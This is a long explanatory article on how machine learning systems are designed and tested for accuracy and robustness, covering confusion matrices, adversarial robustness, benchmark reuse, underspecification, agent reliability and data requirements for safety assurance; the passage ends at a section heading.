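# Designing machine learning systems for accuracy and robustness, and testing whether they have it

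## What accuracy, robustness, design and testing mean

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The accuracy of a machine learning system is how well it performs its intended task, and its robustness is how well that performance holds when inputs or conditions change. Some laws, including Article 15 of the EU AI Act, now require both.

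Before a road bridge is built, an engineer calculates the load it will carry from the strength of the steel and the dimensions of the beams, with a safety margin added. A load test on the finished bridge mostly confirms that figure. Someone who builds an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, has no comparable calculation. They choose a type of model, collect labelled pictures, train the model, and then measure its error rate on pictures it was not trained on.

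Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, trace the difference between ordinary software and machine learning to where the logic comes from. Programmers write ordinary code deductively, from rules, while training produces a model inductively, from data, so a fault can be in the data as easily as in the code. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, go further and say that learned models lack a design specification.

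### Training, validation and test data

The basic vocabulary comes from supervised learning, in which every example has a known right answer. The model is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns an output f(x), such as "pedestrian". It contains adjustable numbers, millions of them in a typical neural network. Training changes those numbers a little at a time until f(x) matches the known answer y on as many training examples as possible.

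A model can get every training example right and still have learned nothing that carries over to new ones. Deep networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, as Kuwajima and colleagues point out. Developers therefore hold some data back from training. With 10,000 labelled photographs, they might train on 7,000 and set aside 1,500 as validation data and 1,500 as a test set. They use the validation data to choose settings, such as the number of layers, the size of each training step and when to stop training. A team might train twenty versions and keep the one with the best validation score. It then scores that version on the test set, which it has not used for training or for choosing between versions.

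Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the split between training and test sets as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. Developers may do anything they like with the training set, and then compare their models on the test set. They need not explain why a model should work, as long as it scores well on data it has not seen. An authority approving a bridge would not accept that standard, but it has served machine learning very well.

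### Validation, verification and testing

The word "validation" can be confusing because engineers outside machine learning already used it to mean checking that a product is fit for its intended use. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework for managing AI risk, takes this sense from an international quality standard, under which objective evidence must confirm that the product meets the requirements of a specific use. In machine learning, "validation" can also mean choosing between versions of a network, which does not provide that evidence.

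Medical devices are one field where the two senses of "validation" conflict. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers applying to sell a device not to use "validation" for training and tuning. The agency calls training, tuning and the scoring done during tuning "development", and reserves "test data" for data used in later checks. The FDA was still planning a final version in April 2026, according to MedTech Dive.

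Engineers also distinguish verification, which checks whether a product meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it is fit for its intended use. Suppose a specification requires a detector to find 95% of the pedestrians in daylight photographs. A detector that does this can correctly pass verification and still fail validation for a car that will be driven at night, because the specification covers only daylight.

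"Testing" also has two meanings. According to Marijan and Gotlieb, machine learning researchers test a model to estimate and improve the accuracy of its predictions. Software testers examine the behavior of a whole system that includes the model, and they assess reliability and efficiency as well as correctness.

### Accuracy

Take a detector that reports whether a photograph contains a pedestrian, and a test set of 1,000 photographs of which 100 do. A table that sets the true answers against the model's answers is a confusion matrix. The numbers here are invented:

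| | Model reports a pedestrian | Model reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No pedestrian | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The proportion correct is (80 + 860) / 1,000, or 94%. Precision is the share of the model's reports that are right, which is 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the model detects, which is 80 of 100, or 80%. The 40 false alarms are called false positives, and the 20 missed pedestrians are called false negatives.

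A program that never reports a pedestrian would get 90% of these photographs right but miss every pedestrian. A score of 94% is only four percentage points better than that. Whenever one class is rare, the proportion correct can make a poor program look excellent.

Which errors matter most depends on the job. *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* (Turri, Dzombak and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a military system that spots vehicles in overhead images. On a short reconnaissance mission, false positives do the most harm because they can overwhelm someone who has to decide quickly. In long-term surveillance, there is time to dismiss false alarms, but missing a vehicle may be harmful. A model could therefore be good enough for one mission but not the other, even with the same confusion matrix.

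An engineer can also specify the confusion matrix in advance, as a requirement. In an example from Kuwajima and colleagues, a driving system has to recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles by day, when there are many pedestrians, and 85% of each by night. These targets are more informative than a single accuracy figure such as 87%, because they separate pedestrians from vehicles and day from night.

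Researchers usually use "accuracy" to mean the proportion of outputs that are correct. In a wider sense, it means how well a system performs its intended task, which a confusion matrix can't fully capture. NIST adopts a definition of accuracy as closeness to the true values, but adds that measures of it should also consider how people and the system work together and whether results carry over beyond the training conditions. A system can score well on a narrow measure and still perform its intended task badly. Turri and colleagues give the example of Facebook, which wanted to foster social connection and measured progress by time spent on the site and the number of posts users interacted with. Its algorithm raised those figures by showing people posts that upset or angered them, and so became worse at fostering social connection.

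### Robustness

NIST defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including uses that nobody anticipated. No one can test for this without first listing the circumstances. Researchers generally consider natural change, random corruption and deliberate attack.

Natural change is a difference between the conditions in the data and those in use. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) gives the example of a network trained on clean, sunny-day images, which may struggle in rain. The general name for such a difference is distribution shift, and it can also come from a new camera, a new way of collecting data, or users who change their habits.

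Random corruption is damage to the input, such as blur or noise from a faulty sensor. The usual test for image models applies 15 kinds of corruption, one at a time, at five levels of severity. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) argues that corruptions occur together in many settings, so a model may handle each kind alone and still fail on an image that is both dark and blurred.

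In a deliberate attack, someone alters the input in order to cause an error. The altered input is an adversarial example. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, describe a spam filter that lets a message through once the sender deletes a single unimportant word. The damage can be large: adversarial sentences inserted into a reading-comprehension test cut one score from 75% to 36%, according to Marijan and Gotlieb. (The score was the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.)

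*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) distinguishes attacks from other disturbances by intent. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) draws a distinction that is more useful to a tester: noise from the environment is usually independent of the input, whereas an attacker tailors the change to the input. Averaging over random samples therefore gives a fair estimate of the harm from noise, but for attacks the tester has to look for the worst case.

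#### The local definition

The worst case has a precise form, which *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) states in its usual version. A classifier f is robust at an input x, for a distance ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x.

For images, "within distance ε" often means that no pixel value changes by more than ε. The largest ε for which the statement holds is the robustness radius at x.

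Robustness at x is hard to establish because the definition covers every allowed change to x. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If each may move up or down by as many as 8 brightness levels out of 255, there can be 17 to the power 3,072 altered images, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. A single altered image with a different output disproves robustness at x, but there are far too many images to prove robustness by testing each one.

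The definition also does not depend on the true label. A constant classifier that returns "cat" for every picture satisfies it perfectly, at every input and for any ε, because f(x′) and f(x) are always both "cat". With ten equally common classes, this classifier is right 10% of the time. Zhang and Sun use this example to set aside any notion of robustness that ignores the true labels. They are right to, because robustness in this sense is worthless on its own, since even the program that never reports a pedestrian is fully robust.

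Only a constant classifier can be robust at every input. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains why. If a classifier puts two inputs in different classes, its output must switch somewhere on a gradual path from one to the other, and at that point an arbitrarily small change to the input alters the answer. Every useful classifier therefore has inputs at which it is not robust, and the realistic aim is to keep them away from the inputs that occur in use.

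#### Robust accuracy

Liu keeps apart some quantities that papers often run together, which has led to claims that look contradictory and are not. One is the proportion correct on unaltered inputs, A. Another is the share of predictions that stay the same under a given change, A\*. From these follows the share of predictions that are correct after the change. With two classes, a prediction ends up correct if it was right and stayed put, or was wrong and flipped, which gives

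A·A\* + (1 − A)(1 − A\*).

A model with A = 95% and A\* = 90% comes out at 86%. The formula is symmetric in the two quantities, so a shortfall in stability lowers the result as much as an equal shortfall in accuracy. But the formula holds only if a change is as likely to flip a right answer as a wrong one. Random noise may come close to meeting this condition, but an attack does not, because the attacker tries to flip right answers.

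The standard measure of robustness to attacks is robust accuracy. It depends on a perturbation set, which specifies the versions of an input x for which the model's output should stay correct, such as all those that differ from x by at most ε per pixel. Robust accuracy is the fraction of test inputs x, with true label y, for which f(x′) = y for every x′ in the set. The set includes x itself, so the model must also classify the unchanged input correctly, and the constant classifier scores only 10%.

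Robust accuracy generally can't be computed exactly, because doing so is NP-hard (no fast general method is known), as *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes. Testers instead find upper and lower bounds. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, an attack succeeds on 300 of those, and there is a proof for 500 others that no attack can succeed. Robust accuracy is then between 50% and 60%, with 100 images undecided. A better attack would lower the upper bound, and a better proof method would raise the lower bound. A proof that no attack within a given perturbation set can succeed on a given input is called a certificate.

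All of this assumes that the right answer stays the same throughout the perturbation set. Liu calls changes that alter the true class relevant, and the others irrelevant. Erasing part of a handwritten 8 can turn it into a 3, and a model that still answers "8" is then wrong because it is insensitive to the change. Whoever chooses the perturbation set can therefore be wrong in assuming that it contains only irrelevant changes.

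### Design and measurement

A design method is a choice that engineers make before they know the result, when they can give a reason to expect a particular effect on accuracy or robustness. For example, they might add blurred copies of the training images because the camera will vibrate. Measurement is observing the accuracy or robustness of an existing system, as when a team scores a finished model on its test set. Some common practices are harder to classify as design or measurement.

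A detector fails a test because it misses pedestrians on rainy nights, so the team collects 5,000 pictures of rainy nights and retrains it. Kuwajima and colleagues recommend this loop of finding weak points and gathering data for them, and Marijan and Gotlieb describe the same practice with adversarial examples. The failed test is a measurement. Choosing to collect those particular pictures is design, because the team made the choice before the new model existed and had a reason to expect fewer misses in the rain, though it couldn't predict how many fewer. A team that adds whatever data is at hand and looks at what happens has no such reason, so it is not designing, even if its model improves a lot.

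Tuning on a validation set is mostly measurement, even though it settles what the model will be. A team that trains twenty versions and keeps the best had no reason beforehand to expect that version to perform best. It found out by testing all twenty, and any design went into deciding which twenty to try.

A mathematical proof that a finished network is robust at certain inputs is measurement by the definition above, because it reveals a property that the network already had or lacked. The proof resembles the bridge engineer's calculation and covers more altered images than any test could, but it applies only to the inputs that somebody chose to check. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* warns against treating local proofs at selected points as proof of robustness everywhere. It is design when engineers restrict the network before training so that its outputs cannot change faster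 than its inputs, as in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, because they then know in advance that a robustness guarantee will be easy to compute, whatever the training data. They still have to measure how many test inputs the guarantee covers.

In practice, design and testing alternate. Developers choose a design, train the model, measure how it performs and choose again. Turri and colleagues want testing in every phase of development because errors found late take the longest to fix. Bridge design also relies on testing, since engineers calculate with a figure for the strength of steel that somebody got by pulling samples apart.

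Design and measurement support different kinds of claims. A test score supports a claim about one model on inputs like those in the test set. That claim needs no theory of why the model works, but the score no longer supports it once the team retrains the model or the inputs change. A sound reason for a design choice can also apply to models that nobody has trained yet and conditions that nobody has tried. The reason for adding blurred images to the training data is a rule of thumb, so no one can use it to calculate how many errors will go away. A proven limit on how fast a network's outputs can change can rule out every successful attack within ε of a given input, whereas after a thousand failed attacks, the next could still succeed. However, the proof covers only small changes of the kind it was stated for, which do not include the effects of rain.

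## What a test score shows and what it leaves open

Suppose a classifier gets 95% of its test images right, and its developers tell a customer that it will be right 95% of the time in use. The score alone does not support that forecast, which also needs four premises:

- The test cases represent the cases that the system will meet in use.
- The test set did not influence the model.
- The score measures what matters to the people who depend on the system.
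- The world and the model stay as they were when the test took place.

Chance also affects the score, since another random sample of images would give a slightly different one, but that error is easy to calculate and shrinks as the sample grows. Testing on the wrong kind of images is a worse problem, because adding even a million more of them would make the score more precise without correcting it.

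### Test cases that do not match use

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) presents a hypothetical classifier that tells dogs from cats in photographs. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The vendor promises a customer in Germany that it will be right 90% of the time. To check this, the customer asks two experienced testers, who each pick 1,000 photographs.

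| | Dogs | Cats | Right answers | Proportion correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 940 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 860 | 86% |
| Use in Germany | 429 | 571 | about 907 | 90.7% |

The last row follows from the ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, which is about 3 to 4. Both testers marked every photograph correctly, but a customer who hired only the second would reject a classifier that performs as promised.

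The repair is to keep the results for dogs and cats separate, and to weight them by how often each animal turns up in use:

3/7 × 85% + 4/7 × 95% = 90.7%.

Either tester could have reweighted the results this way, but the margin of error would have grown. The first tester's would roughly double, because that test has only 100 dogs and reweighting raises their share of the result from 10% to 43%.

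Reweighting fails if the test data lack a kind of case that occurs in use, because then there is no result to weight. It also fails if the error rate varies within a class. Say a third of the dogs are black, and the classifier recognises 65% of those and 95% of the rest, so it still recognises 85% of all dogs. A tester whose dogs are all golden retrievers will measure 95%, and reweighting by species will then give 95% for the whole job. Splitting the dogs by colour would fix this, but only if the tester has thought of colour and has some black dogs in the test data.

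Wiesbrock's main application is self-driving trains. A tester needs to know how often different kinds of weather, track, signals and people near the line occur, alone and in combination. Wiesbrock concedes that nobody can realistically refine the classes until the error rate is uniform within each one, and argues that any approximation is better than none. That is fair for estimating an average, but a rough model doesn't protect against a kind of case that nobody thought to include.

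The usual test set is a random part of the data that the developers collected, so it resembles the training set and shares its flaws. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports on image classifiers whose training data contained an irrelevant feature, such as a watermark, that usually appeared with one label. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) The validation data had the same flaw, and choosing settings by validation score produced models that relied heavily on the irrelevant feature. When the feature was easy to detect, the models used almost nothing else, and their scores fell steeply on the minority of images in which it pointed to the wrong label.

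### Reuse of the test set

Researchers compare image classifiers on benchmarks, which are shared public test sets. By 2019, researchers had competed for almost ten years on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and on the much larger ImageNet. Teams kept the designs that scored well and built on them, so the field might, in effect, have been tuning its models to the same test images.

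Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by repeating the procedures used to create the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. They collected new images from the original sources, which for ImageNet meant Flickr photographs from about the same years. Two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, at least ten paid crowd workers looked at each candidate image, following the original instructions. The new CIFAR-10 test set had 2,000 images, and the new ImageNet test set had 10,000.

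Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and sampling error could account for only about one point of the drop. But the ranking of the models hardly changed.

The newest models lost less accuracy on the new tests than older models did. If reuse had inflated the old scores, the newest models should have lost the most, since their designers had the longest history of test results to learn from. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reuse was an unlikely cause of the drop, although they couldn't rule out that reuse had lowered every model's accuracy on the new tests by about the same amount.

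They also showed that scores depend heavily on which pictures are chosen. For each candidate picture, they recorded the share of crowd workers who agreed that it showed the class in question. They then built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels, that required different levels of agreement. Average scores were 11.8 points lower than on the original test for the set with the least agreement, and 2.1 points higher for the set with the most.

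The 11.8-point drop was on the set that was meant to match the original in agreement, but Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that it did not match. Some of the new pictures got high agreement from ten workers by luck, just as a fair coin can land heads ten times in a row and look rigged until it is flipped more. This happened more often in the Flickr pool because it contained more unclear pictures. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each picture, average agreement was 85.2% for the old test and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5.

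Reusing the same test for a decade seems to have done much less harm than people feared, at least for image classifiers. This may not hold for language models, whose training text can include the test questions. More worryingly, the same models scored more than ten points lower on a new test that careful researchers built by following the original instructions.

### What an average leaves out

A score counts every error as equally bad and gives every test case the same weight. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, object to both. Mistaking a person for an animal is a different kind of error from mistaking a cat for a dog. A missed stop sign matters more when there are pedestrians in the picture. A system that is right 99% of the time can still make severe errors in the remaining 1%.

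Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that detects people on a railway line and must miss a person at most once in 100 million cases. It misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the average miss rate is almost exactly the permitted rate, although the system misses people with dark skin at twice that rate. The remedy is to apply the limit to each group separately. Choosing such measures is part of choosing targets.

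An average can also favour the wrong model. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares two ways of training a text classifier on data in which a cue about actors usually agreed with the right label. With standard training, the classifier scored 87.0% on test texts where the cue agreed with the label, 75.9% on texts without the cue and 57.4% where it pointed to the wrong label. With a method meant to discourage reliance on such cues, the scores were 72.6%, 71.6% and 67.1%. Standard training has the higher plain average, 73.4% to 70.4%, but the other model is the better choice for anyone who expects the cue to become misleading in use.

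### New conditions

Even a representative test reflects only conditions at the time of testing. If the data later change, a problem known as distribution shift, the effect on a model's score is partly predictable. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that models that did better on data like their training data also did better on shifted data. This held for many kinds of shift and for tasks including the classification of satellite images and wildlife photographs, but the relationship was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for a set of tissue images. The finding is more useful for choosing a model than for forecasting its accuracy, since a model can keep its rank and still lose 11 points, as happened with ImageNet.

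Later work found conditions in which even the ranking doesn't carry over to new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to reverse it, so that the models that score best on familiar data do worst on new data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same reversal within standard benchmarks, where averaging had hidden it. In some cases it affected more than half of the new data.

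*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) includes an example from chest X-rays. Some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of the patients at a second hospital, even though their average performance there still looked high. Models with better overall diagnosis did worse on patients with an enlarged mediastinum, the central part of the chest. The researchers found such groups by training thousands of models and searching for cases that the best ones got wrong. A search like that will tend to find something, so the 75% shouldn't be read as typical. But the researchers set aside cases that were simply hard, and the groups they found made sense as groups, which is hard to explain by chance.

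Some methods try to estimate a model's score in new conditions without labelled data, for instance from how confident its answers are. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested a range of these methods and found that they failed on data where an irrelevant attribute was strongly correlated with the label, which is where a warning would be most useful.

### Models with equal scores

When a team retrains a model, the new version can behave differently from the old one even if it gets the same test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data.

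Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model of how a disease spreads, β is the number of people each infected person infects per day at the start, and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data can determine only that difference. With invented numbers, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 and fit the early data equally well. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and under 5% in the second.

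Neural networks have millions of such parameters, and their final values depend partly on arbitrary choices. Training starts from random values, which depend on a number called the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. They also made 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, which shared their early training and differed only in the random choices of the final stage. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to expose a particular weakness. Some of these inputs were ImageNet pictures with the most severe level of corruption, and others came from ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average proportion correct, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

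| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 score almost the same on ordinary pictures. On pixelated ones, their scores are spread more than 20 times as widely, and the ordinary score did not reliably predict which copies would do well. The spread is small for changes in brightness and for ObjectNet. Even so, two copies gave different answers on about half of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 16% of the ordinary ones.

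Models with similar test scores also behaved differently in other fields. A hundred versions of the language model BERT were almost equally good at judging whether two sentences meant the same, but they differed widely in how strongly they associated professions with men or women. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The evidence from models for skin conditions is weaker, because chance could explain most of the variation between copies within each skin type.

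Underspecification differs from a flaw in the data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons use to mark suspicious spots. Using the ink improves a model's score on such photographs, so the models that score well will all fail when the ink is absent. In an underspecified problem, the data don't determine which features a model relies on, so that depends on the random seed used in training.

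These results are compatible with the finding by Miller and colleagues that scores on old and new data rise together, because Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with nearly equal scores. A ten-point lead on a familiar test is usually good evidence of a lead elsewhere, but a lead of a tenth of a point is not. Salaudeen and colleagues add that even a large lead can be misleading for part of the population.

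### Scores under attack

A robustness score can also be too high because the attack tries only some of the changes in the perturbation set and may miss a harmful one. The share of images that survive the attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy on those images. Chance, by contrast, can make an ordinary test score too high or too low.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls the gap between a model's true risk and the risk measured with a given attack the model's obscurity to that attack. This gap can arise by accident. Most attacks follow the gradient, which shows how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. If the gradient is zero or misleading, the attack misses harmful images nearby. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*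 (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a model whose outputs were so extreme that the computer rounded almost the whole gradient to zero. Dividing the outputs by a constant made a standard attack far more effective without changing any of the model's decisions.

Uesato and colleagues tested five published defences with attacks that need no gradient. The defended models had been between 15% and 75% accurate under earlier, weaker attacks. Under the new ones, four of the five fell below 10%, and three of those fell below 1%. The fifth defence, adversarial training, trains a model on attacked images, and its accuracy held at about 47%. Such failures were typical of the period. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences to be incorrect.

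Croce and Hein then combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a standard test that needs no manual tuning, and ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. A slightly stronger version gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in every case but one. For 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence. It can't be more than a minimum, because someone may always find a better attack.

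A robustness score means little without the name of the attack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, used milder attacks because AutoAttack brought nearly every model without special training below 10% accuracy. Milder attacks are a reasonable way to tell weak models apart, but the resulting scores don't show how well a model would withstand a determined attacker.

### Agents built on language models

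Language models now work as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as web browsers and databases. Agents' average scores have risen quickly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents have also become more reliable. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of 165 general assistant tasks, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline.

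To measure consistency, researchers ran every task five times under the same conditions. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs on a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of their runs. One always solves the same 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest, so its consistency is 1. The other succeeds on every task four times out of five, so its consistency is 0.36. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but can never be sure that the second will succeed on a given task.

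The robustness tests compared a system's ordinary score with its score when tools were made to fail at random, the data was reformatted, or the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning.

Overall reliability improved much less than the average score did, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. The parts moved differently:

- Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.
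- Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but many still did worse when the instructions were reworded.
- The newer models' confidence matched their success rates better. On GAIA, though, they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong.
- In customer service, the newer models broke the rules much less often.

Higher scores had not made the models in this study much more predictable. Reliability might still improve on its own once agents are good enough, and an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, but these models were far from that point. The evidence is also limited, because it comes from two benchmarks, with one way of connecting the models to their tools on each, and the overall figure depends on how the researchers chose to combine the measures.

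Earlier work had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the study's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The models scored much higher on those than on the full set. They also looked less overconfident, because a wrong key makes a confident right answer count as a mistake. An agent with web access may also look up the answers to fixed tasks. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new variants of their tasks.

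How much unreliability matters depends on whether someone checks the work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to a programmer who reads its output, but it would be unacceptable if it issued refunds by itself.

### What measurement does well

Test scores are most useful for comparing models. When two models are tested on the same pictures, harder pictures lower both scores, but the difference between them changes much less than either score. This is why the ImageNet rankings held up when the scores fell. A buyer choosing between two classifiers can often rely on a test that would be useless for predicting how many errors either will make.

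Tests are also good at finding faults, and for this the test cases don't need to be representative, because a failure on a rare case still reveals a fault if the label is correct. D'Amour and colleagues describe three ways to look for faults. A tester can compare scores between groups, such as patients with different skin types, or change the conditions for the whole test set, for instance by using a new camera. The third way is to alter one detail of a single input, such as changing "a man is walking" to "a woman is walking", and see whether the output changes when it should not.

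Finally, a test can disprove some claims that it could never prove. One successful attack disproves the claim that a system is robust at a given input, but disproving a claimed error rate takes more than one error. As Wiesbrock points out, one panda classified as a gibbon is no evidence against a promised error rate of one in 10,000, because a system with that error rate is bound to make some mistakes. But if a vendor promises at most one error in 1,000, and a representative sample of 1,000 cases contains 20 errors, the promise is almost certainly false.

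## Designing for accuracy through data and training

A learned model has no design specification, because nobody could choose its millions of parameters by hand. Kuwajima and colleagues regard this as unavoidable and propose specifying the data instead. The test data would serve as the requirement, defining the conditions in which the model must work and how well it must do in each. Engineers would then choose training data to meet that requirement, and those data would serve as the design. With the usual random split, the requirement depends on whatever data the team happened to collect.

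The full requirement for their driving system, whose targets by day and night appeared earlier, also covers the weather and how common each condition is:

| Condition | Share of the environment | Pedestrians to recognise | Vehicles to recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rainy day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rainy night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

Rain makes recognition harder, but the required rates are the same as in fine weather, so a team can see before training that rain will need extra work. It can also check its data against the shares. If only 2% of its test pictures show rainy nights, it needs to collect more of them.

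In 2019, Kuwajima and colleagues knew of no widely accepted process for designing training data. Several organisations have since written one. AIST, a Japanese government research institute, published its *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* in 2020. ISO/IEC 5259-3, an international standard on managing data quality for machine learning, followed in 2024, but it "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics" (IEC, 2024). Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* outlines a European standard, in draft in June 2025, whose contents range from planning a dataset to keeping test data independent. EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, has its own process, which it calls learning assurance. These documents have largely settled which questions developers should answer about their data, but developers still have to work out how much data they need for a given accuracy.

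### From the operating domain to the data

One well-documented process is *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), from the University of York. Developers who follow it produce evidence at each stage of development to support an argument that the learned component is safe enough for its use. Researchers have applied it to SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, similarly uses an illustrative road-sign detector for a self-driving vehicle in the UK to show how to apply a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles.

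The first step is to state the operating domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Hawkins describes it with six features: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and how badly it is damaged. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each and the others three, which makes 1,728 combinations. The detector has to reach a score of 0.90 on stop signs across all of them. (The score is mean average precision, which combines precision, recall and how closely the detector's boxes fit the signs.)

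Data requirements come next, and they concern four properties. Data are relevant if they resemble what the system will meet, complete if they cover the conditions in which it will work, correct if their labels and measurements are right, and balanced if each class or group has enough examples. Hawkins sets requirements for each property and then checks about 52,000 images against them:

| Property | Requirement | Result of the check |
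|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images resemble those from the vehicle's camera and show only signs used in the UK | The images came from Germany and a different but comparable camera; the team removed signs not used in the UK |
| Completeness | Images cover every viable combination of conditions | Too few images showed heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones |
| Correctness | Each box drawn around a sign contains all of it, even where something hides part | The team trained its labellers and checked random samples |
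| Balance | Every UK sign has the same number of images | Signs warning of wildlife were rare, so the team merged them into one class; it also dropped surplus speed-limit signs |

The table shows how this work typically goes, including the compromises. Deleting German signs makes the remaining images relevant, but it doesn't add any of the British signs that Germany doesn't use. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, an earlier survey, gives German road signs as its example of irrelevant data for a system meant for UK roads. Merging the wildlife signs restores balance by making the task easier, since the detector no longer has to tell one animal from another.

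Completeness is even harder to achieve. The images show 43 classes of sign, so one image of every class in every combination of conditions would take 74,304 images, more than the whole collection. Some combinations can't occur, but a detector needs more than one image of each that can. AMLAS gives a coarser example, with 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, which still makes 16,856 combinations. It acknowledges that most practical systems can't achieve completeness. Developers have to find the gaps and explain why each is acceptable. This is useful discipline, but the explanation depends on their judgement of how the model will behave where they have no data.

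A dataset can also be balanced in one respect but not in another. AMLAS cites DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure, where 93.6% of the training data came from men. Requiring the data to be balanced by sex would have exposed this before training.

Labels need a specification too. If a system must place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position, someone has to decide which part of a pedestrian counts as the position. The AMLAS example uses the edge of the body nearest the road. How labellers settle disagreements also matters. In a study of eye disease that AMLAS reports, three retinal specialists labelled images by majority vote and then by discussing the cases until they agreed. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the second set of labels. A model can learn wrong answers from wrong labels, and testing it against wrong labels can count some of its right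 answers as mistakes.

### Choosing a model and analysing its errors

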